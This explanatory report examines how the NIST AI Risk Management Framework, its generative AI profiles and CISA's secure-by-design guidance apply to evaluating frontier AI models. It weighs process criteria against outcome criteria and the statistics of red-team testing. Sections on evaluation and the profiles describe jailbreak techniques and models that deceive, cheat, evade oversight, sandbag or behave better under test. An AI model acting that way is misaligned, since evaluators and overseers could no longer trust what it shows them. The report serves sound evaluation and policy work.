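# Using the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and CISA's secure-by-design guidance to evaluate frontier AI systems

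## What the two frameworks ask for and what evaluating a frontier model involves

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that build, buy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards, released it in January 2023. Secure by design is a software security principle that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, began promoting in 2023. It shifts much of the burden of securing a product from customers to the company that makes it.

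NIST wrote its framework for any organisation with any AI system, and CISA wrote its guidance for software makers in general. Neither agency intended its document as a test for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Researchers, agencies and legislatures have since used both documents, or criteria like them, to judge these models and the companies that develop them.

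### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). NIST gathered views through a request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework isn't specific to any sector or use, so a hospital and an AI company can both apply it.

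NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the working part of the framework, divides four functions into 19 categories and those categories into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a short statement of an outcome the organisation should reach.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and a risk culture for the whole organisation | 6 | 19 |
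| Map | Works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests and tracks the risks it has mapped | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides which risks to treat, how to treat them and whether to go ahead | 4 | 13 |

Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help someone break into computer networks. Under Govern 2.3, the company's executives take responsibility for decisions about that risk. Under Map 5.1, staff write down how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Measure 2.6 calls for regular safety evaluations, and Manage 1.1 calls for a decision on whether development or deployment should proceed. If the company releases the model, Manage 2.4 requires a way to switch it off when it behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and Manage 4.3 requires the company to tell affected people about incidents. NIST expects organisations to start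 with governance, usually move on to mapping, and then keep repeating the cycle.

NIST also allows organisations to choose which subcategories to use, and writes that the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist". This complicates scoring a developer against all 72 subcategories, because a company that adopted only half of them would still be using the framework as NIST intended. A companion Playbook, also voluntary, suggests practical steps for each subcategory.

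A profile adapts the framework to one technology, sector or use. NIST published one for generative AI in July 2024. In April 2026 it released a concept note for another, which will point critical infrastructure operators towards specific practices for the AI they use.

The other half of the document explains what all this activity is for. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), trustworthy AI has seven characteristics:

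- *Valid and reliable.* The system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing so over time. NIST treats this as the base for the other six.
- *Safe.* Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- *Secure and resilient.* It keeps out unauthorised users, withstands unexpected events, and degrades gracefully when it cannot.
- *Accountable and transparent.* People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, at a level suited to their role.
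- *Explainable and interpretable.* Explainability concerns how the system works, and interpretability concerns what a given output means in context.
- *Privacy-enhanced.* Its design protects the privacy of the people whose data it touches.
- *Fair, with harmful bias managed.* The organisation looks for harmful bias and acts on it.

These characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy when data are sparse. NIST does not rank the characteristics beyond making validity the base, and it leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgment.

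The NIST framework also "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be, and risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Where no law or sector guideline sets a tolerance, the organisation should define a reasonable one. This is sensible for a company with a narrow product in a regulated industry, because a regulator has often set the limits already. A frontier developer has had far fewer outside limits to adopt, so it can end up setting its own limit and then reporting whether it has stayed within it. NIST acknowledged in 2023 that where questions about tolerance remain unresolved, "a risk management framework is not yet readily applicable" in some contexts.

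The framework makes one firm statement about extreme risk. Where a system presents unacceptable risk, NIST writes, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage that risk sufficiently. One of its examples is a system where "catastrophic risks are present". But the statement appears in the explanatory chapters and is not one of the 72 subcategories in the Core tables. The nearest subcategory, Manage 1.1, requires a decision about whether to proceed but does not specify what the decision should be. An assessor who works only from the Core tables would therefore not score a developer on whether it was prepared to stop.

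### Revision, and the switch to "super intelligence"

NIST had planned a formal review of the framework by 2028. The White House brought a revision forward on 23 July 2025, when it directed NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST had published no revised text by early December 2026. Its main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still offers version 1.0 beside a notice that a revision is under way, so any mention of a published "AI RMF 2.0" is a mistake. NIST will update the Playbook only after it updates the framework, according to a notice on *Govern*, the Playbook's chapter on the first function.

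The wording of the Core gives some idea of what the instruction would change. Govern 3 covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, and Map 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context, so both are obvious candidates for rewriting. It is less clear whether Measure 2.12 would change, because it covers the environmental impact of training a model but never mentions climate. No subcategory mentions misinformation. The subcategories on safety and security testing, which matter most for frontier models, don't concern diversity, climate or misinformation, though NIST could change them for other reasons.

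On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI), according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that the order covers correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts across the executive branch. The order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence to define SI, so the new term covers the same systems.

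This is easy to misread, because the AI industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and a federal document about SI may not concern that at all. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, uses the term in guidance for its examiners to cover banks' systems for credit decisions and fraud detection (OCC (2026) also lists customer service). Usage is also inconsistent. Giella found both terms on the websites of several departments. NIST retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) within a day of the order, but the framework listed on that page still has "AI" in its name. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI models, now appears in NIST documents as CAISSI.

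### CISA's secure-by-design principles

CISA and partner agencies published guidance in 2023 that sets out three principles for software manufacturers. The agencies wrote it for those companies' senior executives as much as for their engineers.

The first principle is that manufacturers take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. If attackers keep breaking into customers' systems because a product ships with a default password, the manufacturer should treat the password as a defect and remove it rather than just warn about it in the manual. Security features should also come switched on and at no extra charge.

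The second principle is radical transparency and accountability. Manufacturers should publish accurate information about the vulnerabilities in their products, including the underlying type of coding error, so that customers can protect themselves and other companies can avoid the same error. CISA made this a principle partly because such disclosure can embarrass a company that finds and reports many of its own flaws.

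Under the third principle, leadership from the top, executives have to treat security as a business goal and pay for it, because engineers can't put security ahead of a release date unless someone senior backs them.

CISA's staff have said that their guidance for manufacturers also applies to makers of AI systems. "AI is a type of software system," wrote Lai and Spring in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They want AI developers to treat customers' security as a core business requirement from the first idea for a product to the end of its life, and to make systems that are secure out of the box, with few or no changes to their settings.

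The principles are not enforced, and companies sign CISA's later Secure by Design Pledge voluntarily. The principles are also limited in scope. Lai and Spring use a definition under which a secure product "reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" who try to reach devices, data and connected infrastructure. This definition covers intruders but not a paying customer who asks a frontier model for help with a weapon, so a product could satisfy all three principles even if its model provided that help. Lai and Spring leave the debate over guardrails for the most powerful systems to others, but argue that any resulting guardrails will depend on secure underlying software.

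### What evaluators examine in a frontier model

Evaluators of a frontier model examine its capabilities, safeguards and behaviour, and its developer's security and governance. The methods and the access evaluators need differ a good deal between these areas.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including harmful tasks. In the simplest version, evaluators give the model problems with known answers and count how many it solves. The problems have to be new to the model, because a model trained on them can score well from memory. This is one reason to value a programme like NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on exclusive data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described its launch in July.

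Evaluators measure uplift, the difference that access to a model makes to what a person can do, because scores on a question set are weak evidence of it. They might give one group of participants the model and another group only ordinary internet search, set both the same task, and compare the results. CAISI's draft guidance on the method, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift studies come closer to measuring the harm people worry about, but they are slow and expensive, and a study with few participants can easily miss a real effect. A low result in any capability evaluation may also reflect the evaluators' lack of effort or skill, for example if they gave the model poor instructions or no tools.

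Safeguard evaluations test the protections that a developer has added, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or running a separate filter over its answers. Evaluators attack these protections by disguising a forbidden request as fiction, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, or hiding instructions in a web page that the model will read during a task. A filter that stops a curious teenager for an hour may not stop a funded team for a month, so a claim that safeguards "held" is useful only if it describes the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) has a draft taxonomy, open for comment until 18 December, that classifies such attacks partly by these attributes. If the developer lets people download the model, they can remove many of the safeguards, so the capability results become more relevant.

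Behavioural evaluations test what a model tends to do when nobody is attacking it. A model that can deceive its user may never do so, or may do so whenever the truth would lower its score. In a typical test, evaluators put the model in a simulated job, give it an opportunity to cheat or evade oversight, and count how often it does so. These results are probably the hardest to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. NIST warned more generally in 2023 that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in operation. Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring a system's behaviour in production, which helps only after release.

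To examine the developer, evaluators need access to the company as well as the model. They read its policies, interview staff, and test whether outsiders or employees could steal the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. NIST lists the theft of models among common security concerns. To assess governance, evaluators check who can delay a release, what information that person receives, and whether anyone has ever used the power. The Govern function and CISA's principles apply most directly here because they were meant for organisations.

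NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Capability evaluations mostly bear on how serious a harm could be, and the other evaluations mostly bear on how probable it is. A developer therefore provides only half of what a risk estimate needs if it publishes only capability scores, or if it reports strong safeguards on a model whose abilities nobody has measured.

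### Process criteria, outcome criteria and four questions

A developer can meet a process criterion by showing that an activity took place or that a document exists, but an outcome criterion requires a measured result that reaches a stated threshold.

Measure 2.1 is a process criterion that requires an organisation to document the test sets, metrics and tools it used in testing. A developer that tested its model on only 20 easy questions would meet it by documenting the test. Measure 2.13 covers the effectiveness of the testing itself, but it only requires the organisation to evaluate that effectiveness and record the findings. A developer that found its tests were poor and recorded this would meet it too.

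Measure 2.6 is the closest thing in the Core to an outcome criterion. It requires the organisation to demonstrate that a system is safe before deploying it, and that the remaining risk stays within the organisation's risk tolerance. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance, so somebody has to set the threshold. A hypothetical threshold, such as "expert attackers with 100 hours obtain no usable answer to any of these 50 requests", would make Measure 2.6 a testable outcome criterion.

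Most of the Core is closer to Measure 2.1. The wording of 37 of the 72 subcategories calls for some kind of documentation, and none contains a numerical threshold. Under Measure 1.1, the organisation should properly document even the risks that it will not or cannot measure.

Process criteria are still useful, because without the record that Measure 2.1 requires, no outsider could repeat a developer's test or notice that it had only 20 questions. Outcome criteria also have weaknesses. NIST warns that measurements can be "oversimplified, gamed, lack critical nuance", and a developer with a fixed threshold to reach has a reason to train for the test. There is also no agreed way to measure some of the gravest risks, and a threshold on a bad measure could do more harm than having none. Still, if a process criterion is used on its own, a developer can meet it by documenting careless work.

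Whether a criterion constrains anyone depends on more than its wording. Four questions help identify what else matters, and they apply equally to a framework, a government test or a statute. Measure 2.6 illustrates how to use them.

1. *What does the criterion demand?* A demonstration that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within tolerance, and that the system can fail safely.
2. *What evidence satisfies it?* NIST mentions metrics for reliability, robustness, monitoring and response times, without fixing a test or a score. The organisation chooses both.
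3. *Who checks?* Measure 1.3 calls for internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. A company can therefore use the framework as written without letting any outsider see its results.
4. *What follows from failure?* The organisation makes its own decision under Manage 1.1 and may go ahead. NIST has no penalty to impose, so any consequence has to come from somebody else, such as a customer who writes the framework into a contract or a legislature that writes it into law.

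## The NIST framework rewritten for general-purpose models

The AI RMF contains little that is specific to large general-purpose models. NIST and a group at the University of California, Berkeley have each written a profile to fill that gap. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, covers models that produce text, images, audio and other content. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for the profile. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the profile, like the framework, remains available as voluntary guidance.

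### NIST's twelve risks and its suggested actions

NIST starts from twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What NIST includes |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or design help for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
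| Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Heavy use of computing and energy in training and operation |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Worse performance for some groups, and output that is too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | Users who over-rely on an AI system, avoid it without reason or become emotionally entangled with it |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation at scale |
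| Information security | Help for cyberattackers, and attacks on a model, its data or its weights |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data, models and software that nobody vetted or can trace |

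NIST then suggests actions for managing these risks. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts more than two hundred. Each action belongs to one AI RMF subcategory and has a code. GV-1.3-002, for example, is the second action under Govern 1.3, the subcategory on matching risk management to an organisation's risk tolerance. The action is to set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and review them before approving a release. NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses, in this case CBRN, confabulation and dangerous content.

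NIST provides actions for only some subcategories, including 15 of the 19 in the Govern function. One of the four without actions is Govern 2.3, under which executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. The original subcategory still applies, since NIST intends organisations to use the profile alongside the framework and its Playbook. Coverage is uneven because NIST's public working group confined itself to governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance, meaning records of where a piece of media came from and how it was made. Four of the ten actions under Govern 6.1, which covers third parties, mention provenance. These four are useful against deepfakes but of little use against a model that can break into networks.

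A frontier developer would find more under Govern 1.3. Besides the thresholds, NIST suggests writing a test plan before developing a highly capable model and using it to periodically evaluate the risk of CBRN misuse and offensive cyber capabilities (GV-1.3-003). It also suggests a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007). A developer can complete all three actions by writing documents. The plan doesn't have to state what would trigger a halt, and NIST gives no figure for the minimum thresholds, so a company could set them low enough for every model to pass.

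NIST also softened the AI RMF's one firm statement about extreme risk, that development and deployment should cease where "catastrophic risks are present". The nearest action in the profile, GV-1.3-006, replaces that phrase with "large-scale risks could occur", and the suggested response is to re-evaluate the organisation's risk tolerance. But the profile now lists a plan to halt as a separate action with its own code, so an assessor working through the profile would at least look for such a plan.

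### Frontier risks with little or no coverage

NIST limited the profile to risks that already had evidence behind them in mid-2024, and left out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". Its twelve risks therefore do not include loss of human control over a model. The entry on human-AI configuration concerns mistakes that people make about AI, such as trusting it too much, rather than loss of control. NIST discusses deception mainly in terms of users believing false output, including a model's false claim to be human. The list has no entry for a model that recognises when evaluators are testing it, or that deliberately scores badly on a dangerous task (known as sandbagging). Evaluators care about both because either could make a capability evaluation worthless.

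NIST includes CBRN weapons in its list of risks, but its assessment of them is out of date. It cited research in which language models gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine provided. NIST noted that this finding applied to the models studied, and it doesn't show what a model released in 2026 could do.

NIST groups two kinds of cyber risk, help for attackers and attacks on the model itself, under the heading of information security. It applies this tag both to the test plan for offensive cyber capabilities and to GV-1.6-001, which is adding generative AI systems to a company inventory. An assessor who counted completed actions by tag would give a developer the same credit for either.

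NIST's rule of waiting for evidence reasonably keeps guesswork out of official guidance, but it works best when the technology changes more slowly than the guidance. NIST said future updates might add risks, though the 2025 White House instruction to revise the AI RMF concerns deletions. If NIST applied that instruction to the profile, the entries on information integrity and environmental impacts would be the obvious ones to change, and the instruction would add nothing on loss of control.

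### The Berkeley profile

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) were more willing to include risks of this kind in their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Most of them work at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. They published a first version in 2023, before NIST had finished its own profile, and version 1.1 in January 2025. The profile keeps NIST's functions and subcategories and adds guidance under each for developers of the largest models. The guidance also covers models that a company uses only internally, because people with access could still misuse them.

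The Berkeley profile singles out nine steps as the minimum. A developer following them for a new model would first list foreseeable uses and misuses (Map 1.1) and ask whether any could have severe or catastrophic effects (Map 5.1). It would set risk-tolerance thresholds (Map 1.5) and use red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, to look for dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities (Measure 1.1). It would also track important risks that nobody can yet measure. It would then use all of this to make a go or no-go decision, and repeat that decision before each major stage of development, deployment or investment (Manage 1.1). A developer that planned to make its model downloadable would release it in stages first, since it could not shut the model down afterwards.

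Much of this has a counterpart in NIST's profile, and version 1.1 of the Berkeley profile borrows some of NIST's actions. The main difference is priority. Barrett and colleagues quote NIST's statement that development should cease under catastrophic risk and attach it to Map 1.5, one of their minimum steps. An assessor using the Berkeley profile would therefore have to ask at what point a developer would stop.

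The Berkeley profile also has a longer list of risks, including loss of understanding and control of a system, and a system's capability to manipulate or deceive people. Version 1.1 added sandbagging, situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test) and backdoors that may be impossible to remove from a model. Agentic AI (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) appears only on the list of subjects for future versions. This is a large omission because developers now sell such systems as their main products.

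A companion document applies the profile's draft guidance retrospectively to foundation models, but the profile itself contains no scores or rankings from that exercise. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B were counted as the frontier in August 2024, so the exercise is several model generations old. Retrospective assessments by outsiders also depend heavily on what a company has published. If its documents do not mention a step, the company may have skipped it or may have taken it without saying so.

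*Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) says that investors and consumers may struggle to use the AI RMF to judge an organisation. NIST has published maturity scales for cybersecurity and privacy, which grade how thorough an organisation's practices are, but the AI RMF has none. The Berkeley profile gives an assessor a better list of questions, but it leaves the developer to choose the thresholds and is as voluntary as the AI RMF.

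### Functions, lifecycles and threats

Both profiles organise risk management by function, meaning the kinds of activity an organisation should carry out. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) compared this functional approach with two others from cybersecurity. They were looking for ways to build defence in depth, which means using several protective layers so that nobody relies on any single one.

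| Approach | Starting point | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Activities an organisation must carry out | Protections that help against unknown as well as known threats | Hard to set priorities or judge how well threats are covered |
| Lifecycle | Stages from design to operation | Safety work starts early | Can miss activities that span all stages, and ignores what outsiders do |
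| Threat-based | Methods that attackers use | Defences match real attacks | Covers only deliberate attackers |

To prevent the theft of model weights, a company using a functional approach appoints someone to protect them and reviews that person's work. Under a lifecycle approach, it decides which protections the weights need during training, during testing and after release. Under a threat-based approach, it starts with the ways thieves have got in before, such as by using a contractor's stolen password, and checks whether it has a defence against each. A company could have a security department that looks excellent on paper and still have no defence against a stolen password.

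Ee and colleagues recommended starting with the functional approach because the AI RMF and its early Berkeley adaptation made it the most detailed of the three in 2023. They wanted the other two developed alongside it. For the threat-based approach, they proposed extending work such as ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the research organisation MITRE, to cover attacks that use AI models against other targets. They also wanted a detailed catalogue of AI safeguards, comparable to NIST's catalogue of roughly 1,000 safeguards for ordinary cybersecurity.

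To illustrate the approaches, Ee and colleagues applied the functional and lifecycle versions to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023, which included red-teaming and public reporting of societal risks. They found significant gaps in three areas: governance that supports a culture of risk management, pre-deployment reviews that depend on the results of risk assessments, and monitoring and incident response after release. The gap in pre-deployment review is probably the most serious, because a company could keep its promise to red-team a model, find something alarming and still release it.

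The paper presents this gap analysis as illustrative. It compares companies' promises with a framework, so it can't show what the companies did in practice, which may have been better or worse. It also predates most of the safety frameworks that developers have published.

### An attempt to measure the gaps

Ee and colleagues noted that a functional framework's coverage of threats is hard to judge. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that coverage for the AI RMF with its Playbook, the UK data protection regulator's AI toolkit, and the EU's ALTAI, a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Their method does not support their best-known result, that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed.

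Five researchers read each document line by line and recorded "security concerns", meaning recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written. They found 136, 78 of them in the NIST material. They rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and sorted the results into low, medium, high and extremely high risk. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset in surveys that took about an hour on average.

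The "compliance-security gap" is the number of concerns rated high or extremely high divided by the number of all concerns. The high-rated concerns are called "unaddressed", but no step in the calculation checks whether the document addresses them elsewhere. The denominator also counts only the flaws the researchers found, whereas a claim about unaddressed risks would need a list of the security risks facing AI systems. As a result, a document with one serious flaw and no others scores 100%, while one with 50 serious flaws and 50 trivial ones scores 50%. Adding more trivial flaws would improve a document's score by lowering it.

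The published percentages do not follow from the paper's own counts either.

| Document | All concerns | High or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF and Playbook | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |
| EU ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |

With the counts given, the three documents are almost level, and the ranking that Madhavan and colleagues discuss disappears. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the NIST figure at 56.41%. One of their tables also swaps the NIST and EU rows, although the text makes clear which is which. They kept the 69.23% figure in the abstract of a revised version in July 2025.

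Two of the paper's other measures have similar problems. The "root cause vulnerability score" is each type of cause's share of the total risk. Because the shares add up to one, their average is always one divided by the number of types. The paper sorts the NIST and UK concerns into four types and the EU concerns into three, so the published averages would be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.33 whatever the documents contained. The "attack vector potential index" is meant to capture exposure to attack. Squaring each type's share of the concerns and adding up the squares reproduces all three published values to two decimal places, so in practice the index measures how far the concerns cluster under one type of cause.

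Madhavan and colleagues' examples are more convincing than their arithmetic. The largest group of NIST concerns, 32 of the 78, involves under-defined processes, such as "regular tracking" with no frequency and "acceptable limits" with no definition. The researchers agreed closely about which passages raised concerns. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) similarly criticizes the AI RMF and other frameworks, which "mandate that risk be assessed but do not prescribe how". The AI RMF is voluntary, so "mandate" is too strong, but the rest of the criticism is fair.

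### Rewriting Measure 2.7 as an outcome criterion

Measure 2.7 is a good example of such wording. Under it, an AI system's security and resilience should be "evaluated and documented".

A developer can meet Measure 2.7 by evaluating its model's security and documenting the result, even if the test is weak or the result is poor. For example, a developer could train its model to refuse 20 well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, then test the finished model on the same 20 prompts and report that it refused them all. The developer would also meet the measure if 15 of the prompts had worked, as long as it documented this. This weakness matters more when a company can cite the framework in its legal defence, as Colorado's original AI Act allowed before the state replaced it in 2026.

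An outcome criterion has to specify a threat, a test, a threshold and a checker. Here is one hypothetical version.

| Element | Measure 2.7 as written | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Whatever the organisation identified earlier | A member of the public with an ordinary account disguises a request for code to break into a hospital network |
| Test | Any evaluation | 300 independent attempts, drawn at random from a private pool that the developer has never seen |
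| Threshold | None | No attempt produces working code |
| Checker | The organisation's choice | An outside laboratory that owns the pool, runs the test and can hold up the release |

Meeting the threshold with 300 failed attacks and no successes rules out success rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates. Let *p* be the true chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 1% and *n* is 300. More generally, after *n* attempts with no successes, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

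At a million such requests a day, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 successes. The real number may be far smaller, but this test could not show that. To support a limit of 0.01%, the laboratory would need about 30,000 attempts without a success, and that limit would still allow 100 successes a day. Supporting a limit of one success a day would take about three million attempts. Automated testing makes numbers like these feasible for some threats, but it doesn't help much where a specialist has to judge every answer.

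The rules for repeating the test matter too. A system with a true success rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer could make trivial changes and try again with fresh prompts, the same system would have about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 tries. A system with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would still fail about a quarter of the time. To allow one success and keep the same 1% bound, the laboratory would need about 475 attempts instead of 300.

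All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers will send. Real attackers read each refusal, change the wording and try again, and some use software to search through thousands of variations. When one of them finds a prompt that works, others can copy it. The success rate for later requests may then be close to 100%, even though none of the 300 random attempts got through. The original calculation is still correct for the pool of prompts in the test, but people are no longer sending those prompts. If the 300 attempts are rewordings of a single trick, they are not independent and amount to little more than one attempt.

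For adaptive attackers, the criterion has to limit what a search for bypasses can find. The laboratory could give a team of experts 200 hours and a description of the safeguards, and let them learn from each refusal. The system would pass if the team found no reliable bypass. This tests a much more realistic threat, but each team counts as only one observation. If ten independent teams all failed, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed is still about 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 teams, all of them failing, and nobody is likely to hire that many. A sensible criterion would probably combine the expert search with a limit on how long the developer may take to detect and close a new bypass after release.

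The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning goes further and argues that benchmarks can't measure an AI system's security, because security is a property of the whole system. It notes that software security engineers began with external penetration tests and over 30 years came to rely on standards for how companies build their products. This is a good argument against treating a test score as proof that a system is secure, but a weaker one against testing, because one working attack is enough to show that a safeguard has failed. The rewritten Measure 2.7 is better at identifying weak safeguards than at confirming strong ones, while the version NIST published does neither.

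### Who should set the tolerance

NIST leaves it to the user to decide whether the limit should be 1%, 0.01% or one success a day, because it designed the framework to be "use-case agnostic" and flexible enough for organisations of every size and sector. No single tolerance would suit a spam filter, a diagnostic tool and a model that can attack computer networks.

Some authors regard this as a strength. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the framework's expectations as "intentionally outcome-oriented", because organisations can fit their evidence and controls to their own sector and attitude to risk. "Outcome" here means something looser than a measured result that reaches a threshold, so two developers could test the same model, get the same result and reach opposite conclusions while both using the framework properly.

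The first argument against NIST's choice to let companies set their own risk tolerance is that severe harms would fall mostly on people outside the company. A company that tolerates too many errors in its own spam filter suffers most of the harm itself. If its model helps someone attack a hospital or release a pathogen, most of the victims will have had no say in the tolerance, and the damage could exceed the company's total assets. A tolerance that is reasonable for its shareholders may therefore be far too high for everyone else.

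Competition makes this worse, since a developer with a strict limit may have to delay a release while a rival goes ahead. Risks also add up across companies. If five developers each accepted a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances were independent, the public would face a nearly 5% chance of one each year.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) contrasts the AI RMF on this point with an approach meant only for high-risk, advanced AI. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems* (Tech Policy Press), members of the Berkeley team call for standards that include criteria for unacceptable risk, a legal duty for developers to meet them, and regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them. The team's profile could supply some of the content of these standards, but it can't legally require developers to meet them.

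The best defense of NIST's position is that nobody can measure the annual probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to check it against a limit. An official limit of 1% or 0.01% would look precise, and developers would produce equally precise estimates to match it. This is a strong objection to setting a tolerance for catastrophe as a whole, but a weaker one to limits on things evaluators can measure, such as how often a specified attack succeeds or how long an expert team takes to find a bypass. An outside body could set such limits for frontier models and let the owner of a spam filter choose its own.

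## CISA's secure-by-design principles applied to AI models

CISA's guidance on ordinary software leaves fewer judgments to the company than the NIST framework. An assessor can check for default passwords, for example, without asking how much risk the company will tolerate. CISA's approach works well for the accounts, computers and code around a frontier model, but much less well for what the model has learned to do.

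### AI as a type of software

In August 2023, Lai and Spring asked AI developers to adopt four practices from ordinary software security:

- Give each vulnerability a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. Customers can then check whether a particular flaw affects them and whether they have fixed it.
- List a product's components in a software bill of materials, including its models, their dependencies and their data. If one component later proves unsafe, customers can find out whether they have it.
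- Use memory-safe programming languages in systems that process model files. These languages stop a program from reading or overwriting parts of memory that it shouldn't touch.
- Protect the same systems against hidden code. Some model file formats can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens the file, so a downloaded model could take over a computer before it answers a single question.

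An assessor can check most of this without taking a view on how dangerous AI is. A frontier model's training data is probably the hardest item to check, because it may cover a large part of the public web and developers rarely publish a full list. Lai and Spring also point out that attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model. They suggest that a risk-neutral company would restrict access to the model as tightly as access to the data. Under that rule, the developer of a chatbot that anyone can use would train it only on data that doesn't need to be kept private.

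They also make the more contentious claim that AI-specific security problems are "primarily important if the AI-enabled software system is otherwise secure". They accept that such problems exist, such as images that an attacker has altered so that a model misreads them. But an attacker who wants to change a model's output can also break into the computer it runs on, and attackers already have well-established ways to do that.

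### Lifecycle guidelines and red teaming

In November 2023, CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) released guidelines for AI developers, backed by 23 cybersecurity organisations. The guidelines cover an AI system's design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Under them, for example, a developer identifies likely threats during design and checks the origin of outside components during development. The developer protects the model and prepares for incidents at deployment, then monitors the system's inputs and behaviour while it is in use.

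The agencies tied these steps to CISA's three principles and applied them to every type of AI system, "not just frontier models", so the developer of a spam filter gets the same advice as the developer of a model that can attack networks. A later guide in CISA's collection, which the National Security Agency (NSA) led, covers organisations that run AI systems someone else built.

A year after the guidelines, CISA extended its argument from building AI systems to testing them. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa placed red teaming within testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), which engineers have used on software for more than four decades. They define AI red teaming as third-party evaluation, which is narrower than common usage and would exclude a developer's own red team.

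Spring and Bawa argue that three reasons people give for treating AI as a special case also apply to other software: it can endanger lives, it has to be reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and it is unpredictable. On danger, they cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. On reliability, they cite automatic brakes, which have to work on a wet road. On unpredictability, they note that in 2021 a change of a few bytes in network traffic could give an attacker control of NGINX, a popular web server. They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

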